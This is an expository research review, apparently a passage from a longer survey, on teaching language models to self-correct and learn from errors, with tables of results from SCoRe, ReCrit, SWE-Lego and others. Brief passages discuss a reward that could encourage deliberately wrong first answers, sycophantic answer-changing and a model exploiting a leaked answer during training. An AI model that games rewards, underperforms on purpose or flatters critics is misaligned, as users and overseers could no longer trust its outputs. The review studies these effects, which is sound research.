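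Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of 500 competition problems at the first attempt but only 41.4 per cent at the second. The second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 per cent of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 per cent.

### Learning from correction transcripts

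The researchers then fine-tuned the model on corrections it had generated itself, using two supervised methods. In STaR, the model attempts each problem twice, and only the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right are kept for training. Pair-SFT matches a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change right answers. The bottom row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

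| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The supervised methods hardly increased how often models corrected a wrong first answer. Any improvement in second answers came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and one version of Pair-SFT never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this pattern, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then change little. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged.

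The other failure is distribution shift. The transcripts contain the errors of the model that produced them, but fine-tuning changes the model and therefore its errors. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old answers and worse at repairing its current ones. The same happened with code. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent. When it revised its own programs, the second attempt raised its score by 3.0 points before training but lowered it by 1.8 points afterwards.

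### Rewarding the improvement

Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems either by repairing bad first answers or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only learning to repair answers would help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

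SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't gain much by improving its first answers and has to learn to change them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

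Under this formula, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, counting the reward for the first answer, while two right answers earn 2. A model could in principle earn more reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where first answers improved by 7.4 points.

SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics mostly by getting the model to spoil fewer right answers, and in programming mostly by getting it to fix more wrong ones. In mathematics, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 points of that 15.6-point change. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the share of problems the model fixed on its second attempt rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent. The trained model scored 52.4 per cent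 with its first programs and 64.6 per cent with its second.

Both stages seem to matter. Removing the first cut the gain from a second attempt in mathematics from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6, though on 500 problems each difference is only about ten answers. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction. Later work has kept the approach. For example, *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach self-correction to a model that writes code for redrawing charts.

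### When repairs cancel out

A second attempt can fix many wrong answers and still leave accuracy unchanged, if it spoils as many right ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the second attempt it fixes 50 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 50 of the 800 right ones. It has fixed a quarter of its original errors, but its accuracy is still 80 per cent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express this as a formula. If A₁ is the accuracy of the first answers, k the share of right answers the model keeps right and c the share of wrong answers it repairs, the accuracy of the second answers is

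A₂ = A₁k + (1 − A₁)c

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.80. At the same rates, a weaker model would go from 500 right answers out of 1,000 to about 594, and a stronger one would fall from 950 to about 903. A stronger model can lose accuracy because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to lose. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8 per cent of its right answers on school word problems and repaired 23.9 per cent of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent.

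Instructions that make a model better at keeping its right answers mostly make it worse at correcting its wrong ones, and vice versa. When Yang and colleagues encouraged Llama-3-8B to trust its answers, it kept 96.2 per cent of the right ones and corrected 14.6 per cent of the wrong ones, averaged over three tests. When they told it to look for errors, it kept 67.8 per cent and corrected 48.7 per cent. They improved both abilities with supervised fine-tuning, by giving the model a right or wrong first answer as context and training it on the final answer.

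*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into the reward, which depends on both the model's first answer and its second. The model answers a science question, reads a short comment from a user and answers again. The comment may be hostile, neutral or approving, but it contains no information about the answer, so the model can't learn to change its answer whenever it is criticized.

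| First answer | Second answer | Name of the outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

When Qwen3.5-9B was rewarded only for its final answer, its second attempt repaired 3.89 per cent of answers and spoiled 3.72 per cent, so it gained almost nothing. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised repairs to 7.54 per cent and lowered spoiled answers to 3.33 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning tended to raise both rates together, and in one earth science test both were 1.6 per cent. The full ReCrit system repaired 13.54 per cent and spoiled 4.58 per cent, but it also uses another model to decide the final answer, so the reward doesn't account for all of the improvement.

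The small penalty for staying wrong has to be set carefully. When Xu and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.1, the model corrected more wrong answers, but at 0.4 it corrected fewer and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

### Someone else's error

Models also treat an error differently depending on whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, a model corrected a user who gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3, but let the same answer stand when it appeared in its own reply. Tsui measures the difference as

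blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 60 per cent of the user's errors but only 15 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent, because its recovery rate is 75 per cent lower on its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models not trained to reason at length.

Tsui traces this to the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain almost no expressions like "wait" or "hold on", while some datasets generated by reasoning models contain dozens per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 examples from such a dataset cut the blind spot by 76.0 per cent. LoRA had failed with Ye and colleagues' retry data, but Llama's pretraining data, unlike that of their models, presumably included many corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot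 by 89.3 per cent without any training, so the models evidently already had the ability to correct themselves.

A model with a smaller blind spot may still fail to repair most errors. On competition problems, the fine-tuned Llama recovered from 23.2 per cent of the errors in its own reply and 29.5 per cent of those in the user's message. Tsui had inserted these errors, so they weren't the model's own mistakes. When models saw their own mistakes presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may be unable to recognise many of the others, whoever seems to have made them.

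### Trying again without doing better

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model retries an answer and how often retrying helps. They disturbed the model's internal activity so that its answer drifted towards an unrelated topic, such as body positions in an answer about probability. Sometimes the model interrupted itself with words like "wait, that's not right" and started again. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of such recoveries, with the off-topic part masked. The model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed roughly the same.

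The disturbance continued while the model was trying to recover, which may have limited its success. In a larger model without this training, about half of the restarts succeeded under the disturbance, compared with about 95 per cent when the model was given the same off-topic text without the disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues also tried only one training recipe.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found a similar pattern without any disturbance. They fine-tuned two models on long solutions that include further checking after reaching an answer. Training on solutions that reached an answer six times raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than training on solutions that stopped at the first answer. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later checking for only 0.3.

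Kang and colleagues then varied the share of training solutions that contained a wrong answer and its correction, from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9 per cent for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6 per cent for Qwen. However, they counted only corrections made after the model gave a complete answer. Repairing a step halfway through a calculation would improve the first answer instead, so the training may have taught more self-correction than these figures show.

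### Drawing out an existing ability

The best supervised results come from models that already reason at length. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with two such models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Asking them to criticise and revise their solutions to AIME 2024 raised their scores by only 1.6 and 0.8 points. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions and others critiques followed by revisions. Stronger models wrote the critiques after being told whether each answer was right. The researchers kept a revision of a wrong answer only if it reached the right one.

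After training, a model criticises its answer and revises it until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit. The smaller model's average on five benchmarks rose from 51.1 to 61.9 per cent, compared with 53.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. The larger model's average rose from 64.3 to 75.4, compared with 71.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 57.3 per cent with no revision, 62.7 after one round and about 66.5 after further rounds. Most of the larger model's gain came before any revision. The score for its first answers rose from 72.1 to 77.7 per cent, and revision raised it to 79.8.

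Some of the smaller model's gain may have little to do with finding errors. Before training, it scored 20.7 per cent on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25. Many of its answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format, and a second round gives the model another chance to finish. Xu and colleagues don't report how many correct answers became wrong after revision.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that training mainly draws out an existing ability. Their models corrected mistakes much better in English than in Korean. After reinforcement learning in Korean, the models corrected between 2 and 29 per cent of a sample of wrong solutions. When the researchers first fine-tuned a small part of each model on solutions that move from English into Korean, reinforcement learning brought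 the rate to between 53 and 71 per cent in five of six tests. In the sixth, the rate rose only from 2 to 4 per cent, which they attribute to the model solving most of those problems without needing a correction.

Differences in what models can already do help reconcile the positive and negative results. Correction transcripts readily teach a model to check its work and start again, which may be nearly all the training needed by a model that can already recognise and repair its errors. A model without that ability can copy the behaviour without improving its answers. Even a capable model has to know when to leave an answer alone, and transcripts containing only successful repairs don't teach this. SCoRe and ReCrit directly penalise changing a correct answer to a wrong one, while Double-Checker trains the model to judge an answer before deciding whether to revise it.

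## When does a model learn the mistake itself?

Texts that teach correction have to contain errors, and results so far differ on how much harm those errors do. The models that Ye and colleagues trained on retry data rarely repeated its mistakes, even when the mistakes were training targets. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 17 points in mathematics when Wang, Yue and Chen trained it to write unreliable answers. Training a model on an error makes that error more likely after the text that preceded it. The harm therefore depends on whether the model will meet similar text in use, and on how often the same error follows that text.

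### Many different errors or one repeated error

In the earlier example, a solution had two valid next steps and eight invalid ones, and half of the training examples contained an error at that point. The errors were equally common, so each had a probability of only 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for each valid step, and the most likely step was valid. If all the incorrect examples contained the same error, that error would have a probability of 0.5 and would be more likely than either valid step.

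Now let e be the share of examples with an error at this point. A single repeated error becomes the likeliest step when

e > (1 − e) / 2

which means an error rate above one third. With eight equally common errors, the condition is e / 8 > (1 − e) / 2, and the error rate has to exceed 80 per cent.

Chatbots don't always write the likeliest continuation. They usually pick at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If we apply this to whole steps, the model in the example makes an error this often:

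| How the model picks a step | Eight equally common errors (%) | One repeated error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest | 0 | 100 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Temperature 1 | 50 | 50 |

At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the error rate of its training data, so varying the errors doesn't make them less frequent. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned only from these examples. A pretrained model already assigns some steps a higher probability than others, so it may take more or fewer errors in the fine-tuning data to change which step is most likely.

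What the model learns also depends on the text before the error. If "12 x 2 = 24" follows the plain question about pens, the model learns to give it as the answer to a question that users will ask. If it follows a request for an incorrect solution, users will seldom trigger it, although agents trained with such labels still made more faulty calculator calls. Masking avoids the problem more directly, because the model is then never trained to write the error.

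### Masking errors in agents' runs

Masking an error is easy when it fills the whole answer. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to answer a question, criticise its answer and revise it if necessary. When the first answer is wrong, the model is trained only on the critique and the revision. When the first answer is right, the training text ends after the critique, which teaches the model when to stop.

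Errors in an agent's run are scattered among useful steps. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents on about 18,000 runs by a much larger model, which typically took around 60 steps per software problem. A program searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one. The failed step and the message stay in the context, so the agent still learns how to respond to the error. The program doesn't mask steps that reproduce a bug or run tests, presumably because an error message is often the correct result of those steps.

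Masking raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent for one with 32 billion. The gains are 10 and 11 problems out of 500. Tao and colleagues had also arranged the training runs from easy to hard. Masking also helped without that ordering, adding 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger.

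Some of the larger model's errors were very repetitive. It often asked for impossible line numbers, such as lines 345 to 381 of a file with 380 lines. According to the calculation above, a model should learn this kind of error most easily. Tao and colleagues used software to repair such requests while collecting the runs, so many never reached the training data.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, had a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model check each step for errors as Llama-2-7B attempted tasks. In one run, a shopper wanted a beige bath brush and the agent selected green. The Qwen model then wrote, in the agent's voice, that the choice didn't match the request, and selected beige. They collected 708 successful runs with such corrections, added them to ordinary successful runs and retrained Llama-2-7B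 with the wrong steps masked.

The agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.624 without the corrected runs, 0.665 with them and 0.672 when the wrong steps were also masked. Doubling the number of ordinary successful runs instead of adding corrected ones gave only 0.636, so most of the gain came from the corrections. Masking raised the reward from 0.576 to 0.660 on unfamiliar science experiments but lowered it from 0.816 to 0.716 on familiar household tasks, a loss of 14 tasks out of 140. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions may do little harm in the household tasks, so that training on these actions leads the agent to explore more.

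Ordinary successful runs can still contain errors. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on such runs with training on error-free ones, using agents that analyse satellite data by writing Python code. Each kind of training used 1,200 runs, 100 for each of 12 tasks. One set contained only actions that people had checked. The other contained successful runs in which the agent had made errors and recovered, and the researchers trained on it with and without masking. The table shows how many of 176 new tasks the agents completed and what share of their actions caused an error.

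| Training | 4B model, tasks completed (%) | 4B model, actions causing errors (%) | 8B model, tasks completed (%) | 8B model, actions causing errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 45.8 | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free runs | 33.5 | 57.4 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Runs with errors, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| Runs with errors, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 | 46.6 | 18.0 |

Training on error-free runs made errors more frequent than before training. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these runs contain no examples of what to do after an error message. An agent that doesn't know how to respond may repeat the failing action, and each repeat counts as another error. The error-free runs were probably also less varied, because people had to check the code, so the absence of errors may not be the only cause.

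For these agents, learning to write some errors did less harm than never seeing any. Masking then improved both measures. It added only seven completed tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger, but the drop of more than 5 points in the error rate is based on many more observations.

Masking mattered little when Ye and colleagues pretrained models on retry data. This may be because their program spread the errors over many different wrong steps, while agents tend to make the same few mistakes with the same tools, but nobody has measured this directly. The agents were also fine-tuned briefly, and Ye and colleagues found that masking helped much more when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters.

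Reinforcement learning can strengthen errors as well. If an agent makes a mistake, recovers and finishes with an above-average score, the update makes every step of the run more likely, including the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues set the weight of such mistakes in the update to zero. They also prevent the update from making recovery steps less likely when a successful run scores below average, which can happen because their reward deducts points for errors and extra steps. Without these two rules, the smaller agent's accuracy after reinforcement learning was 63.1 per cent instead of 65.9, and its error rate was 7.7 per cent instead of 6.1.

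Masking errors depends on detecting them. A program that looks for error messages will miss an edit that runs without one but does the wrong thing, so the model will still be trained to produce that edit. Chen and colleagues' judge could catch such steps, but they acknowledge that it also made mistakes. Masked errors can still affect the model indirectly, since Gumaan found that models tend to copy failed actions that appear in the transcript.

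### Whole solutions with a wrong answer

Developers often know only that a solution's final answer is wrong, and they usually discard the whole solution even though most of it may be sound. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution in which a model works out a car's average speed from a graph of the distance driven between 6 and 11 a.m. Each grid line stands for 20 miles, but the model reads it as 40. It correctly finds that the trip lasted five hours and that the graph shows a running total, then divides 320 miles by 5 and answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. It also adds up the five hourly distances to check the total, but the check uses the same misread scale. A model that trains on this solution gets one bad example of reading a graph and several good examples of planning and checking.

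Reasoning models are especially likely to mix good and bad steps in a solution, because they often abandon one approach and try another. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, count a step as wrong if it continues from an earlier error, but as right if it repairs the error or starts a new approach. By that standard, a solution can recover from errors several times and still reach a wrong answer.

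Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a base model, on 19,000 long solutions with wrong answers, and separately on 19,000 with right answers to the same problems. The model scored 41.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 34.0 on AIME 2025 after training on the wrong solutions, and 52.8 and 39.4 after training on the right ones. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0 and 13.3, so training on wrong solutions gained roughly three quarters as much over that version as training on right ones. Because both sets covered the same problems, the remaining gaps of 11 and 5 points are a reasonable estimate of how much the errors lowered the scores.

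*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training on as few as 50 wrong solutions drew out a base model's reasoning about as well as training on 50 right ones. Fifty solutions can't teach much mathematics, but they can show a model how to write out its reasoning at length, and that must be much of what this model learned.

Wrong solutions written by a model can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Shape of Thought* when they trained Gemma-2-2B on competition problems, using wrong solutions from a larger Gemma model. They attribute the result partly to the valid steps in those solutions and partly to their style. Before training, the small model already assigned higher probability to the larger model's text than to the human solutions, and the human solutions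 became more useful when a model paraphrased them. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues had seen something similar with code, where repairs of the model's attempts were better training data than a benchmark's correct programs.

Correct solutions still helped more than wrong ones when the same model wrote both. On Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, training on a larger model's wrong solutions raised three small models' scores from almost zero to between 16 and 21 per cent, while training on its correct solutions raised them to between 34 and 38 per cent.

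The kind of error probably matters too. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but do worse with even a few logical errors that corrupt every later step. Isolated slips are also likely to differ from one another, so no single slip becomes the most likely continuation.

### Do wrong solutions transfer better?

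Tian and colleagues report that models trained on wrong solutions scored higher than models trained on right ones on subjects outside the training data. They collected Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, about 3,600 right and 3,600 wrong, and fine-tuned five models on them. The table gives the models' average accuracy on mathematics and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

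| Model | Mathematics, right solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General tests, right solutions | General tests, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

The average advantage on the general tests is 12 points. Tian and colleagues argue that a model keeps learning for longer from wrong solutions because they vary more than right ones, whose shortcuts it soon learns. Models trained on wrong solutions were less certain of their next token while reasoning and used words like "wait" and "maybe" more often. They were also more likely to solve an unfamiliar problem at least once in several tries.

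However, many of the "wrong" solutions may have been right. Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the error in each one. For 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (71 per cent), it put the error in the marking, where either the reference answer was wrong or the software had failed to recognise a correct answer. Gemini may have misclassified some of these, but the experiment is still not a clean comparison of right and wrong reasoning.

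A second experiment used about 8,700 right and 8,700 wrong solutions to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Gemini attributed only 23 per cent of the wrong ones to marking errors. Training on wrong solutions had a much smaller advantage outside the training subject in this experiment, about 2 points in mathematics and 1.4 on tests of planning and medicine. On the general tests, which now matched the training data, training on right solutions gave scores 2.4 points higher on average. The largest benefit of wrong solutions therefore comes from the data with the least reliable labels.

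That leaves the 12-point gap unexplained, because correct solutions with the wrong label shouldn't be better than correct solutions with the right one. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, since Tian and colleagues don't report matching them by question. Solutions that the marking software mislabelled may also have had more varied answer formats, which could help on unfamiliar tests. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of both sets, it scored 65.6 per cent on the general tests, almost as high as when it was trained on the wrong solutions alone. Adding the right solutions evidently did little harm, so on their own they probably lacked something useful.

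Di and colleagues tried the same approach on three models already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions lowered their average scores on seven benchmarks by 1.6, 0.3 and 1.1 points. On the two benchmarks outside mathematics, the average rose for two of the models and fell for the third. A model that already reasons well has less to gain from the sound parts of a failed solution, and it can still learn the errors.

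The quality of the source probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Yang et al. and Tian et al. both trained base models on the failures of reasoning models. In the earlier experiments with calculator-using agents, training on GPT-3.5's failures helped, but training on those of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B hurt. The unreliable answers that damaged Qwen2.5-7B came from websites. An incorrect text can be good training data if the rest of it is better than what the model would write on its own.

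Partly successful runs can be useful for the same reason. Tao and colleagues added to the training data 4,000 coding runs in which the agent found the faulty file but failed to fix the bug. These runs still taught the smaller model how to search a large program, and its score rose from 41.0 to 42.2 per cent.

### Plausible errors

Di and colleagues train one model to make plausible mistakes so that another can learn to reject them. They use the wrong solutions only as the rejected half of a DPO pair, which lowers their relative probability in the second model. The first model gets 1 point for a well-formed solution with a wrong answer, plus a bonus for convincing reasoning. It gets only a small bonus for a right answer and loses a point for a badly formatted solution.

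Training with these pairs raised the three models' averages by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 points after reinforcement learning. But using ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected half of each pair lowered all three averages, by as much as 3.9 points. The ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while the plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument.

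The rejected solutions have to be wrong, because otherwise some of the pairs teach the model to avoid correct solutions. When Di and colleagues dropped this requirement in a test on a model without the earlier reinforcement learning, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0 per cent. The full method raised it to 34.5 per cent.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, also train a model to give wrong answers, but they keep it and use it to score answers. They fine-tune one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. For example, if the question is which substance is a compound, the first copy learns "table salt" and the second might learn "salt water". An answer's score is its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second.

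Suppose the first copy gives "table salt" a probability of 0.40 and "salt water" 0.45, so it would choose wrongly. The second copy gives them 0.20 and 0.60. The scores are

log(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69 and log(0.45 / 0.60) = −0.29

and the combined system chooses table salt. Training raises the probability of the wrong text in the second copy, and the subtraction then counts against that text.

With Mistral-7B, this system answered 81.2 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 66.3 per cent for the copy trained on right answers and 60.0 per cent for the original model. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. The system worked almost as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on right answers. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even unrelated phrases like "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70 per cent.

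Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model had already learned most of the answers, since it couldn't have learned the science from a few hundred wrong ones. They tested only multiple-choice questions, because the system can't easily generate its own answers. The second copy may also have learned to recognise how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help much less on other kinds of task.

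The second copy also shows how easily a model can learn to be wrong. On new questions, it gave wrong answers a higher probability than the original model did and right answers a lower one, although it had seen no right answers in fine-tuning. The wrong answers it learned from were all different, so the simple count of identical errors would have predicted little harm. But all were plausible, false replies to ordinary questions, and the model picked up that general pattern. Unlike the long failed solutions, these short answers contained no sound reasoning that could have offset the error. The effects of narrow training on harmful examples can spread in a similar way, as in emergent misalignment.

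## Does explaining why add anything to showing the right answer?

A model given a wrong answer and then the right one can often infer what changed. Explaining the difference takes more work, because a person or a strong model has to find the mistake and describe it. It is hard to tell from most experiments whether the extra work is worthwhile, because methods that add explanations usually also change the answers the model learns to give.

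### What an explanation can contain

An explanation can show the model where the error is, which rule the faulty step breaks and how correct reasoning would continue. In the pens example, "look again at the 12" gives only the location. "The price is for three pens" gives the reason, and "there are four packs, so multiply 4 by 2" gives most of the correct answer.

Critiques in training data tend to mix all of these. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print one on a problem about the mass of nitride ions that contain 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons in total. The student model had divided the total by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom. The critique identifies that step and explains that a nitride ion has gained three electrons, which makes 10. It then redoes the whole calculation and gets 5.6 grams, although the researchers' published instructions tell critics not to give the full answer.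 It also misses another error, which made the student's result ten times too large.

If a model improves after training on wrong answers paired with critiques and corrected answers, the cause could be any part of the critique or just the corrected answer. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to keep the wrong and corrected answers the same and vary only the text between them.

In self-distillation, a critique clearly gives the teacher information that a correct solution doesn't. Maniparambil and colleagues looked at the teacher's most likely next token just after an error in an attempt at a logic puzzle. When the teacher had a critique in its context, that token changed to a word like "Wait" or "Actually" at 23.9 per cent of positions, compared with 7.7 per cent after sound sentences. When it had the reference solution instead, the rate was 4.9 per cent after both errors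 and sound sentences. But this measures only the teacher's predictions, and a stronger model had written the critiques.

### Mistakes without commentary

The best evidence against explanations comes from prompting, where the model reads a few worked examples and its parameters don't change. But early prompting results favoured explanations. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding explanations to the examples in a prompt helped large models but not small ones.

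In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of mistakes help. Each prompt contained eight mathematics questions with correct worked answers. One version contained only these, another added a wrong answer before each correct one, and another also explained each mistake. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, using the same examples as An and colleagues. The correct answers were the same in every version, and so were the wrong answers wherever they appeared.

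They tried the prompts on seven models and four sets of problems. The table shows how much better the prompts with unexplained mistakes did than the other two, averaged over all models and problem sets.

| Task | Lead over correct answers only (points) | Lead over explained mistakes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer is right | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Correcting a wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.2 |
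| Solving a new problem | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Prompts without explanations beat prompts with them in 88 per cent of all combinations of model, problem set and task. They also beat prompts with 14 correct answers, which were about as long, in more than 80 per cent of cases. Including the mistakes evidently helped, but explaining them usually made results slightly worse.

The models seem to have inferred the explanations without being given them. Alazraki and colleagues had four people rate the models' reasons for judging an answer right or wrong, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.01 when the prompt included explanations, 0.98 when it included mistakes without explanations, and 0.68 when it included only correct answers.

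Explanations did very little harm to the two strongest models. On new problems, Llama 3 70B scored about 0.4 points higher without them and WizardLM about 0.9 higher, while the other five models scored 2.3 higher on average. The longer prompts may have distracted the weaker models. Explanations in a prompt can also lead a model to write another explanation when it should be answering. Alazraki and colleagues allowed very long replies because they anticipated this problem.

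This result might not carry over to training, for several reasons. Eight explanations of particular slips are little help with an unrelated new problem, whereas a training set can explain tens of thousands of mistakes, including many of the same kind. Training also changes the model, so an explanation can have an effect later without being in the prompt. And a small model in training may be unable to infer what a 70-billion-parameter model can. Alazraki and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, but An and colleagues had already found that LLaMA-2-70B did clearly worse when they removed the explanations from its training data.

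Some written advice about errors helps even in prompts. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts a model's errors into categories and adds guidance on selected categories to the prompt. Replacing this guidance with bare descriptions of the categories lowered performance on both datasets in the test. But the guidance included correct and incorrect examples as well as advice, so it also supplied extra correct reasoning. Because it covers whole categories of error, it may also be more useful on a new problem than an account of a single mistake.

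### Changing only the critique

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment in training. Their method, Critique-Guided Distillation, gives the student model a question, its own attempt and a teacher's critique, and trains it to write the teacher's corrected answer. At test time the student sees only the question. They kept the attempts and corrected answers fixed for about 10,000 problems and trained the student with three different texts in place of the critique. The table shows the percentage of test problems the student solved, averaged over three training runs.

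| Text between the attempt and the corrected answer | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critique of the attempt | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| A fixed sentence saying the answer is wrong and asking for a correction | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| A critique of an answer to some other problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Specific criticism beat the fixed sentence on all three tests. The leads are small in absolute terms. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a 5.0-point lead there is two problems. On the easier GSM8K problems, where the student had little room to improve, all three versions scored about the same.

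At least on AMC23, irrelevant critiques lowered the student's score more than specific ones raised it. The student scored 22.5 per cent before training, and it scored lower than that after training on correct answers paired with irrelevant critiques. If it had ignored the critiques, it would have done equally well with all three texts.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the critiques altogether and report a relative drop of up to 114 per cent on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so they must have divided by the lower score. A drop from 37.5 to 17.5 per cent, for example, would give that figure. Removing the critiques also removes any sign in the student's context that the attempt was wrong, so part of the drop may have little to do with explanation.

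These experiments show that the content of a critique can matter even when the answers stay the same, but they don't show which part of the content matters. The relevant critiques could locate the error, explain it and supply correct working, as in the nitride example. Supplying correct working carries a risk, because a student that finds the answer in the critique doesn't have to work it out. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning with access to a full explanation learned to exploit the answer it contained. Without the explanation, the model's accuracy fell to 1 per cent, which is chance level.

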